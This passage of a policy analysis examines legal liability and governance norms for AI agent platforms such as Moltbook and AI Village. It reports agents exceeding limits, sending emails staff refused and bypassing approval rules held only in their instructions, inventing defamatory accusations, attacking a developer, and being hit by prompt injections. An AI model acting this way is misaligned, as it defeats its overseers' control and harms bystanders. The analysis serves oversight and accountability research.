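An operator's duties in the UK depend largely on whether people can see what other people's agents write. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) explains that a site is a "user-to-user service" under the Online Safety Act if users can create chatbots and make them available to other users. The Act treats anything those chatbots write as user-generated content, like a post by a person. The operator has to assess the risk of harmful content, take proportionate steps to reduce it, and make it easy to report illegal posts. Ofcom published the letter after users of one platform made chatbots that imitated dead children.

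Some chatbots fall outside the Act. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) gives the example of one that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, doesn't search several websites, and can't produce pornography. Ofcom does act against AI services it thinks are covered. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* describes two investigations that Ofcom opened in early 2026, into X over its Grok chatbot and into Novi, the company behind Joi.com.

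The Act would do little for most people whom an agent defames. Its duties concern criminal content and content that harms children, while defamation is usually a civil matter. Ofcom can fine an operator, but a fine doesn't compensate the victim.

#### European Union

The Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal content that users store with it, as long as the host doesn't know about the content and removes it promptly after finding out. Hosts don't have to monitor everything. But the protection covers only information that users provide, so it applies more clearly to a post from a connected agent than to text from a model that the operator runs.

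A court in Munich has treated AI text as the responsibility of the company that generated it. The magazine Security Management reports that in 2026 the court temporarily ordered Google to stop spreading false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results. The court found that free-speech protections don't cover these statements because an algorithm produced them. Google said it would appeal.

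#### United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a website, or a user of one, as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A party counts as a provider if it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. So the operator's protection depends on whether it helped create or develop the agent's post.

Hosting and moderating other people's posts is still well protected, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's survey of recent cases. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* cites a 2024 decision, in a case against X, that using AI as a moderator doesn't remove the protection.

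A platform takes on more legal risk when its AI helps write content than when it only moderates what users post. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) discusses two cases about scam advertisements on Facebook. In March 2026 the court in *Bouck* refused to let Meta rely on Section 230 because Meta's AI had allegedly contributed to the text of the advertisements. The court in *Suddeth* allowed the defence because the plaintiffs had focused on how Meta's algorithms promoted the advertisements. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June, on the grounds that federal securities law blocked their claims.

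Courts disagree about whether platforms can be liable for how they rank and recommend content. Quinn Emanuel notes that a federal appeals court let some claims over TikTok's recommendations proceed in 2024, but a New York court treated recommendations as protected editorial choices in 2025. In August 2026, a New Mexico court found that Section 230 didn't protect Meta's algorithms and engagement features, according to Crowell & Moring.

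Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content at all, but they are discussing a company whose own model produced the falsehood. None of these cases involves a forum where strangers' agents supply the posts. Moltbook could argue that it merely displays text from owners' machines. A claimant could answer that Moltbook's own check-in file told the agents to come and post.

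The table gives a plausible reading for each platform, assuming it has users in both countries. No court or regulator has confirmed any of these readings.

| Platform | Who produces the text | Is it a user-to-user service in the UK? | Does Section 230 protect the operator in the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | The operator's own agents | Probably not now, but probably yes while visitors could post in the group chat | Not for what its agents write |
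| Aivilization | Agents that users design and the operator runs | Yes, if people can see or talk to each other's agents | Unclear |
| Social.AI | The operator's own agents | Probably not, if each user meets only bots | Probably not |
| Moltbook | Agents on their owners' machines | Probably | Probably, for posts it only displays |

### One false accusation, four parties

Suppose Clara is an accountant who has nothing to do with an agent forum. Ben's agent confuses her with someone else of the same name and posts there that she is under investigation for taking clients' money. Ana's agent reads this and writes its own post saying that Clara has been convicted. One of Clara's clients finds the second post through a search engine and drops her as their accountant. Neither owner read either post before it appeared.

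| Party | What it controlled | What it knew before Clara complained | Evidence that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, whose agent invented the conviction | The agent's model, instructions and tools, and whether posts needed her approval | Perhaps nothing | Her messages to the agent, its instruction file and memory, and any alerts it sent her |
| Ben, whose agent started the rumour | The same for his own agent, but not what other agents did with its post | Perhaps nothing, unless he planted the claim | The agent's source for the claim, and any request from him to write about Clara |
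| The forum's operator | Which posts appear, how they rank, what the check-in file contains, and how complaints work | Nothing about the truth of the claim | Times of complaints and removals, ranking records, and page views |
| The developer of the model Ana used | The model's training and safeguards | How often the model invents facts, but probably nothing about Clara | The exact model version, test results, and any stored requests |

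According to Otsuka and colleagues, no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents as of April 2026. But ordinary law still applies to them. In the most relevant recent ruling, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a defamation case against Google over 22 statements by its AI, including invented accusations of sexual assault. The ruling doesn't establish that Google is liable, because at this stage the judge had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and decide only whether he could conceivably win. Google had also agreed to assume, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory.

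#### Did it reach anyone?

A defamatory statement has to reach someone other than its target. On an agent forum, most readers may be software, so Clara's case would depend heavily on the client who read the post. The client's departure would also help show that the post harmed her. In a similar case described by Quinn Emanuel, the solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google because an AI Overview falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company. Customers cancelled contracts, and Wolf River is asking for more than $100 million.

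Starbuck's evidence that the statements reached people was a response from Google's AI, which said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was calling the AI unreliable while relying on its output. Judge Adams accepted that the figure might be right, but Starbuck will need better evidence later. A forum's page-view records would be a more reliable measure of how many people saw a post than an agent's own estimate.

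#### Was anyone at fault?

In most US states, a private person suing for defamation has to show that the defendant was at least careless. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. If the defendant is an organisation, the claimant has to show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. When an agent posts on its own, there may be no such person, so a public figure could suffer serious harm and be unable to prove actual malice.

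A complaint can change this. Starbuck alleges that he sent Google's legal department letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements date from 14 August or later. Judge Adams thought it possible that the responsible staff had learned of the problem and did nothing about it. Similarly, once Clara writes to Ana and to the operator with proof that the accusation is false, neither can easily say they didn't know it was false.

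Disclaimers offer less certain protection. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because OpenAI's warnings meant that no reasonable reader would have taken ChatGPT's false statements as fact. That court had evidence of what the reader had seen, but Judge Adams had none about Google's warnings, so she left the question for later. A warning in a forum's terms of service would be especially weak protection here, and a notice on the post itself would be stronger, because Clara's client arrived from a search engine and never saw the terms.

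#### How the responsibility might divide

Ana had the most control over the worst statement. Letting an agent publish accusations against named people without review could well be careless, though she would have a better defence if she had blocked such posts and an attacker had got around the block. Section 230 protects users as well as websites, so she might avoid liability if her agent had only repeated what Ben's agent wrote. But her agent described an investigation as a conviction, which Ben's agent had not done.

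Ben is responsible for his agent's original accusation if he was careless. In many places he could also be liable for repetitions he should have expected, and repetition is easy to foresee on a forum where agents read posts to write more. The invented conviction is harder to foresee. If he planted the rumour so that other agents would spread it, he deserves more of the blame than Ana.

The operator probably isn't liable before Clara complains. US courts have generally held that Section 230 still applies after a complaint, but an operator in the EU can then lose its protection by leaving the post up. In either case, the operator should hide the post while someone checks the claim, because a few days' delay does the forum little harm.

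The model developer is the least likely of the four to be responsible in this example, because Ana chose how to use the model and the developer didn't know about Clara. Google is in a different position in Starbuck's case because it both built the model and offered it to the public. Developers can still face claims, however. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Quinn Emanuel also discuss, a federal court let claims proceed, reasoning that the defendants plausibly owed a duty of care over foreseeable risks of human-like chatbots.

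#### Finding the evidence

Clara can save the posts and her client's email, but most of the other evidence is on computers she can't search. The operator's records could show that Ana's agent fetched the post by Ben's agent before writing its own. Only Ana has her agent's memory and instructions.

An expert could then repeat the with-and-without test described earlier, using the post by Ben's agent. If the agent invented a conviction in 12 of 20 runs with the post and in none without it, the post was clearly one cause. The model's tendency to exaggerate would be another cause.

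Agents' accounts of themselves are poor evidence. Google's AI told Starbuck that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Judge Adams declined to dismiss this claim before either side had gathered evidence, but a model can easily generate a false explanation of its own behaviour.

After an agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, he found no logs of its activity beyond its public actions on GitHub, so nobody can check its owner's claim not to have directed the attack. The agent published a copy of its personality file, but the last several lines were missing. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, to preserve the little evidence there was. The owner had run the agent in a sandbox with separate accounts, which protected the owner's private data but not Shambaugh.

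An operator could require owners to keep their agents' prompts and memory for 90 days, or longer after a complaint. That would help an injured person more than a clause making owners "solely responsible".

### Owners, operators or both

One argument for making owners liable is that they control their agents. They choose an agent's model and instructions, decide whether to review its posts, and can switch it off. The law firm AMLEGALS compares the owner of a Moltbook agent to a principal, the legal term for a person on whose behalf someone else acts, and argues that "the bot did it" is no excuse. The comparison isn't exact, because in ordinary agency law the agent is also a person whom the victim can sue. But it helps explain why owners shouldn't escape responsibility just by paying less attention.

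The trouble is that many victims will never find the owner, or will find one who can't pay. This also weakens the owner's reason to be careful. An owner who thinks only about money will take a precaution if

*c* < *q* × *r* × *L*

where *c* is its cost, *q* is the chance that the owner has to pay for any harm, *r* is the reduction in the probability of harm, and *L* is the size of the harm. Suppose reviewing posts takes $20 worth of time a month and prevents a 1-in-1,000 chance of $50,000 in damage. If the owner would certainly have to pay, the review saves $50 a month and is worth doing. If only one victim in four can trace the owner, it saves the owner just $12.50, so the owner skips it. Reliable ways to trace agents to their owners therefore matter more than the exact wording of the liability rule. Owners also can't inspect a model's training or see every hostile post that might reach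 their agent.

Operators are easier to find than owners and usually have more money or insurance. They can see a rumour spreading between agents, while each owner sees only one agent, and they can stop it for everyone at once. They also benefit from the activity. Regulators may not put enough pressure on them. Tech Policy Press' *Surprise, the One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* complains that US agencies have weakened just as the threat is growing, and that Moltbook "went from launch to heist-fest in 72 hours".

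But an operator can't tell from the text whether Clara was convicted. An operator liable for every false post would have to investigate tens of thousands of items a day or remove anything that named a real person. Some would stop admitting connected agents. The New York court in the recommendation case similarly worried that platforms would face practically unlimited liability for other people's content.

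Liability could instead **follow control**, with each party responsible for taking reasonable precautions within its power. Ana would be responsible for how she set up and supervised her agent, and the operator for its own security, ranking and response to complaints. The developer would be responsible for known faults it could have fixed or warned about.

*Delegation Rights* (2026), by Zhang and Xu, offers some support for this, although it concerns who may decide whether an agent can use a person's account, not who pays for harm. In their economic model, giving platforms full control discourages people from investing in useful agents, while giving users full control leads to too little spending on safety because other people bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu prefer to protect an agent's access only under conditions such as a limit on its request rate, auditable records, and a way for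 its user to withdraw permission. Their simulations use assumed numbers, so the results illustrate the argument but don't show how large these effects are.

Dividing liability by control is the fairest of these options, but Clara would have to prove what four parties did, which could easily cost more than she lost. Courts could help by presuming that a party was careless if it failed to keep records it should have kept. They could also let Clara collect the full amount from any party at fault, and leave that party to recover shares from the others. The second rule would often make the operator pay first, so it should apply only where the operator has itself been careless, for example by ignoring her complaint.

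### When every agent kept the rules

Liability by control works less well when no individual did anything wrong. Suppose the forum lets each agent email one outsider a week, and 300 agents notice the rumour about Clara. Each sends her one polite message asking for her side of the story. At two minutes a message, she needs ten hours to read them. No agent has lied or exceeded its limit, and no owner could see the other 299 emails.

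Some harms caused by groups of agents have a clearer legal remedy than others. If ten agents accurately report that "another agent says Clara is under investigation", each agent's owner can still be responsible for the accusation, because many legal systems treat repeating an accusation as making it. There is no equally obvious remedy when a group of agents sends someone ten hours' worth of polite email.

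*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) discusses the same gap for agents that manage buildings. Even if each agent is safe, it remains unclear who is accountable for an outcome that no single agent chose. Checking each request separately isn't enough, because when one agent uses some of a building's spare electrical capacity, less remains for the next. Clara's time is limited in much the same way, so the cap on combined messages suggested earlier for participants should cover outsiders too. An operator that controls outgoing messages should be responsible for harm if it fails to set or enforce a reasonable cap.

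Ghoroghi also suggests that a rule should be hard to change if the worst harm to people absent from the decision outweighs the worst harm from being unable to change it. Bystanders are nearly always absent when an operator changes its rules. By this test, staff shouldn't be able to lift a cap that protects bystanders just because one week's goal calls for more outreach. The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has yet tested it on a public agent society.

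A cap doesn't help if connected agents send messages from their owners' accounts, where the operator can't count them. Clara might then have a real loss but no careless party to sue. A compensation fund is one answer. Charging $1 a year for each of the roughly 185,000 agents active on Moltbook by October would raise about $185,000, enough to cover many small claims but not four losses of $50,000. The fund could pay without proof of fault, but owners would then have less reason to be careful unless their charge rose after a claim.

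## How the operator's choices compare with norms for deployed agents

Dividing liability by control does not determine which precautions a careful operator should take. Several governments, companies and industry groups have published norms for organisations that deploy AI agents. None of these norms binds the operator of an agent society, but a court or regulator could use them to judge the operator's conduct. The law firm Pillsbury expects the US standards to influence procurement requirements and financial supervision.

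### Who has published norms

The fullest set of norms comes from IMDA, a Singapore government agency, which first published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January 2026. The current edition is version 1.5, dated 20 May and updated on 5 June. It sets out emerging best practices for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA stresses that these organisations remain accountable for what their agents do.

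The American norms are still fragmentary. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a programme that NIST, the US standards agency, began in February. Its aims are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a NIST series on agent identity, was published on 27 October. NIST's draft classification of attacks on agents (2026) is open for comment until 18 December.

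More immediately useful is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with two US security agencies. It lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and the agencies say these may also apply to deployers. (US agencies now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, including simple predictive models.)

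OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software vulnerabilities, published a non-binding list of risks for AI agents in December 2025. Dey and Viradecha (2026) write in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* that its ten risks include hijacked goals, misused tools, prompt injection and cascading failures. Otsuka and colleagues note that OWASP suggests ways to reduce each risk but doesn't define an identity protocol.

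AI companies have published practices too. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) was an early statement of many of the same ideas. More recent accounts describe particular systems, such as the one OpenAI uses to stop a research job within 35 seconds. Tencent described its coding agent's approval rules in a case study for IMDA. The agent can read files freely, but permission to edit them lasts for one session. A suspicious command needs new approval even if the user has already approved similar ones.

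### What the norms have in common

These documents differ in detail but broadly recommend limited permissions, human approval of consequential actions, traceable identities, logs, a way to stop agents, and a named responsible party.

IMDA recommends giving each agent only the tools and data it needs, and prefers limits that software enforces. For example, blocking a tool is better than telling the agent not to use it. People also shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

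A person should approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. IMDA counts sending a message as irreversible, so AI Village's thank-you emails would have needed approval. If nobody is available to approve an action, the software should block it.

Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, linked to someone accountable, and the records should show whom it was acting for. IMDA also wants failure logs that nobody can delete. NIST, NSA and CISA treat saving evidence and shutting agents down as separate practices, and say operators should verify containment before agents resume.

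*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls for an identifiable party to be accountable for each agent's actions, the process it carries out and the limits on it. Naming the model or the platform isn't enough.

### How three platforms measure up

The ratings below are judgements based on public information. None of the bodies behind the norms appears to have assessed these platforms.

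| Norm | AI Village | Aivilization | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | **Partly met:** outreach has limits, but agents can install any software and browse the internet | **Met:** agents can act only in the simulation, and software checks each action | **Not met:** the site limits posting, but owners decide what else an agent can reach |
| Approval of consequential actions | **Partly met:** staff approve first contact, but an agent can still send an email they refused | **Not disclosed:** owners can steer, but the published design has no approval step; few actions affect outsiders | **Not met:** the joining instructions had no approval step |
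| Traceable identity | **Met:** each agent has its own email and GitHub accounts, although they share a token for publishing websites | **Partly met:** the platform knows which account created an agent, but not necessarily who is behind it | **Not met at launch:** linking an agent to a person was optional |
| Logs | **Met:** staff have full transcripts and share them with researchers | **Partly met:** the platform kept profiles and messages, but hasn't disclosed for how long | **Partly met:** the site has the posts, but not agents' memories or instructions |
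| Ability to interrupt | **Met:** staff can stop every agent, although programs the agents started may keep running | **Met:** the university's system runs every agent | **Partly met:** the site can block an account, but the agent keeps running |
| Named responsible party | **Met:** AI Digest runs the platform and all its agents | **Partly met:** the university and its partner are known, but their division of duties with owners isn't | **Partly met:** the terms make owners responsible, but the site may not know who they are |

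AI Village does well on the norms that are easy to meet with a few dozen hosted agents. It falls short where the norms conflict with its purpose, which is to see what agents do with a whole computer. In its advice on OpenClaw, IMDA warns that agents can forget or bypass an approval rule that exists only in their instructions. AI Village could fix this for email without giving up the experiment by routing messages through an outbox on its own server.

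Stability Solutions, a company in IMDA's case studies, runs 26 agents around the clock, almost as many as AI Village, but has been much more cautious. When it built its first agent for outsiders, it gave the agent a separate set of approved information, and staff checked every message before the agent saw it. AI Village's agents all read the open web and can receive email from strangers.

Aivilization does well against these norms mostly because its agents can do very little outside a simulated town. Limiting what agents can do is a legitimate way to meet the norms, and often the easiest.

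Moltbook's poor results come largely from admitting connected agents, but platforms that host strangers' agents can also have weak controls. Dey and Viradecha examined Agentverse, a commercial platform with more than 36,000 registered agents in early 2026. Its logs covered only a recent period and weren't searchable, and all agents on an account shared that account's stored secrets. They conclude that agent platforms in general have few built-in governance controls.

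### One deployer or thousands

IMDA suggests dividing responsibility within an organisation among leaders, product teams, security teams and users. A hobbyist who connects an agent to Moltbook has to do all four jobs. Under IMDA's scheme, Moltbook's operator is closer to an outside service that the agent uses, so it has none of these responsibilities for that agent. IMDA advises deployers to settle obligations with such services by contract, and to reconsider if they can't see enough of how the service works, advice that might well lead an owner not to join Moltbook.

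Reid and colleagues deal with this problem more directly. They divide deployments into three tiers according to what rules the interacting agents have in common:

1. One organisation governs every agent.
2. Several organisations follow a shared agreement, or the rules of a platform between them.
3. Agents meet in an open environment where nobody has central authority.

AI Village belongs to the first tier as long as its agents deal only with each other, and moves to the third when they contact strangers' agents. Moltbook's first months seem to fit the third tier better than the second. The site has an operator and terms of service, as in the second tier, but Reid and colleagues place participants who can't be relied on to follow the terms in the third. Although their framework was written for multi-agent systems, it doesn't directly analyse interactions between two consumers' agents, which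 are probably a large part of Moltbook.

Their advice for the second tier is still the best starting point for a forum's operator. It includes incident reports that all participants share, monitoring of the whole population, and joint tests. Another proposal is for each participant to sign the record of what its agents did. A signature commits the owner to one version of the record, though it doesn't prove that the record is true. In the earlier example of a false rumour about an accountant, a signed record would make it harder for an owner to change the story after a complaint.

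#### Harm when every agent complies

The strongest reason for rules that cover the whole population of agents is that checking each agent separately can miss the harm. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. In markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no direct way to communicate. An inspector who looked at only one algorithm would have found it working as intended, making money for its owner.

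IMDA says researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems create different kinds of risk, while Reid and colleagues go further and argue that governing them is fundamentally different. Both recommend testing agents together. This works at AI Village, but Moltbook can't test agents that haven't joined yet. Reid and colleagues suggest simulating the missing agents, perhaps with copies of the operator's own agents, though they acknowledge that this is less realistic. Copies would be an especially poor substitute on a forum with many models, since the towns in Emergence World turned out very differently depending on which models were in them.

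The US standards agency NIST plans one set of security controls for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. These controls protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they should help against stolen keys, but they probably won't help when 300 agents each send someone a polite email.

A combined cap on messages would help with the emails, but Ghoroghi points out that approving requests one by one encourages agents to race for anything they share. If a platform allowed an outsider to receive three messages a week, the fastest agents would use up the allowance, whether or not they had the best reasons to write. An operator could instead collect requests for a day and have staff choose among them.

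#### Incidents without a clear cause

The US incident guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines a "control incident" too narrowly for an agent forum. Under its definition, an agent must break through the operator's limits without being told to by its operator or an attacker. An AI company can often check this because it knows what instructions it gave. Moltbook's operator can't see the instructions owners give their agents, and attackers are common on the site. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempted prompt injections there in 72 hours.

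If an agent on Moltbook leaked its owner's files, the cause could be the model, the owner or a hostile post. The leak would clearly be a control incident only if the model caused it. An agent forum should therefore report the harm first and work out the cause later. The responsibilities of developers, deployers and users are also unsettled, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying them as future work.

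### Approval in a large population

IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. A common response is to reserve human approval for riskier work. In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos sorts its internal IT requests by how much damage a mistake could do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests on its own, such as password resets. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and doesn't handle the remaining 10%.

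Requiring approval for only some actions reduces the reviewers' work, but the work still grows with the number of agents. If 30% of actions need approval, 10,000 agents generate as many requests as 3,000 agents would if every action needed it. At AI Village's autumn 2025 rate, reviewing outreach from 10,000 agents would take hundreds of people, as calculated earlier.

Reviewers can also approve requests without reading them carefully. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers refuse requests and how quickly they decide. A low refusal rate could mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention, but it could also mean that agents have learned to ask only for reasonable things. An operator could tell these apart by occasionally adding test requests that ought to be refused, such as emails with invented endorsements, and counting how many the reviewers approve.

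On a large platform, people should mostly approve kinds of action, and software should enforce their decision each time. For example, staff could allow agents to reply to anyone who signed up for messages, but block first contact with everyone else. Reid and colleagues also suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and its effect in a market. A forum could similarly delay posts that contain commands, so that staff have time to stop one without having to approve them all.

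IMDA's advice on OpenClaw includes giving agents fixed procedures and not leaving them unsupervised for long. Both conflict with the idea of an agent society, where agents are supposed to carry on by themselves. An open-ended platform can't follow this advice literally, so it needs stricter limits on what its agents can reach.

### Who checks from outside

Some AI developers have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026 that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information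 and ask them to delay publication.

Researchers have had to study Moltbook almost entirely using public data. An evaluator inside the company could find out how many distinct owners there are, who cast suspicious votes, what the site deleted, and how often its AI moderator was wrong. To learn what owners told their agents, the evaluator would also need a sample of owners who agreed to share their instructions and logs.

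AI Village is much more open, since researchers can study over a year of transcripts, which lets outsiders check many of the staff's claims about the agents. The transcripts are less useful for checking the staff, because they may not include complaints from bystanders or the reasons for approving a message. AI Digest also pays for some of the research through its grants. An evaluator who looked at the complaints and approval decisions would add more than another study of the agents' conversations.

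A small operator probably can't afford a resident evaluator. Binksmith says AI Village costs about $120,000 a year to run, and one experienced full-time evaluator could cost as much. Giving an evaluator a few days of access each year would be more realistic. Meta could easily pay for more at Moltbook, but it doesn't appear to have announced anything like the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

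### Whether strict norms would end small experiments

The main argument against strict norms is that their fixed costs burden small platforms more than large ones. If a full set of tests, documents and audits cost $50,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would add about 42% to AI Village's running costs, or roughly $1,850 for each of its 27 agents. Spread across the 185,000 or so agents active on Moltbook by October, the same amount would be 27 cents each. The rules could therefore close AI Village, which shares the most about its agents, while barely affecting Moltbook, which shares the least.

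If that happened, the public would lose findings like AI Village's, which showed that agents can start an email campaign truthfully and begin inventing claims after several messages. AI Village published this although it was embarrassing, while a large company might find the same thing in private testing and say nothing. AI Village's mistakes have also been fairly small so far. For example, most of the autumn emails went to addresses that didn't exist.

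But small projects can do serious harm. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was a single agent with a single owner, so an exemption based on size would have covered it. It makes more sense for duties to grow with what the agents can reach and do. Companies already do this internally. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, sorts its agents into five levels of agency. The lowest levels go through a quick review, and the highest need additional technical controls.

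The levels below are a proposal for agent platforms, based on the cases above. Each level includes the duties of the levels before it.

| What the agents can do | Example | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Act only in a sealed simulation | A closed trial | A named person in charge, logs, and a stop that works |
| Talk to the public or take instructions from it | Aivilization, Social.AI | AI labels, a way to complain, and protection for minors and people in distress |
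| Contact outsiders, publish or spend money | AI Village, or the single agent that attacked Shambaugh | A separate identity for each agent, enforced limits on outreach, and a no-contact list |
| Act for many owners, with access the operator can't see | Moltbook | Checks on owners, monitoring of the population, incident reports, and outside evaluation |

An operator's duties within a level should also grow with use. One person can read every message when the agents send ten a month, but that won't work for 75,000 requests a day.

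One objection is that an operator could understate what its agents can do. This is hard to do on a hosted platform, where an evaluator can test whether an agent can send an email. On a forum for connected agents, the operator often doesn't know what the agents can do, so it should assume that some of them have access to private data and money.

Platforms can also change level, as AI Village did in autumn 2025 when its agents began contacting strangers. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes require a new review, and it treats a new model or more autonomy as major changes. Under this approach, the new model added to AI Village that October might have led to a full review, in which the operator could have asked whether the agents would soon start emailing charities.

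A small operator can also choose a level it has time to oversee. It could keep its agents inside a simulation for most of the year and give them email only in weeks when someone has time to read their messages before they go out.
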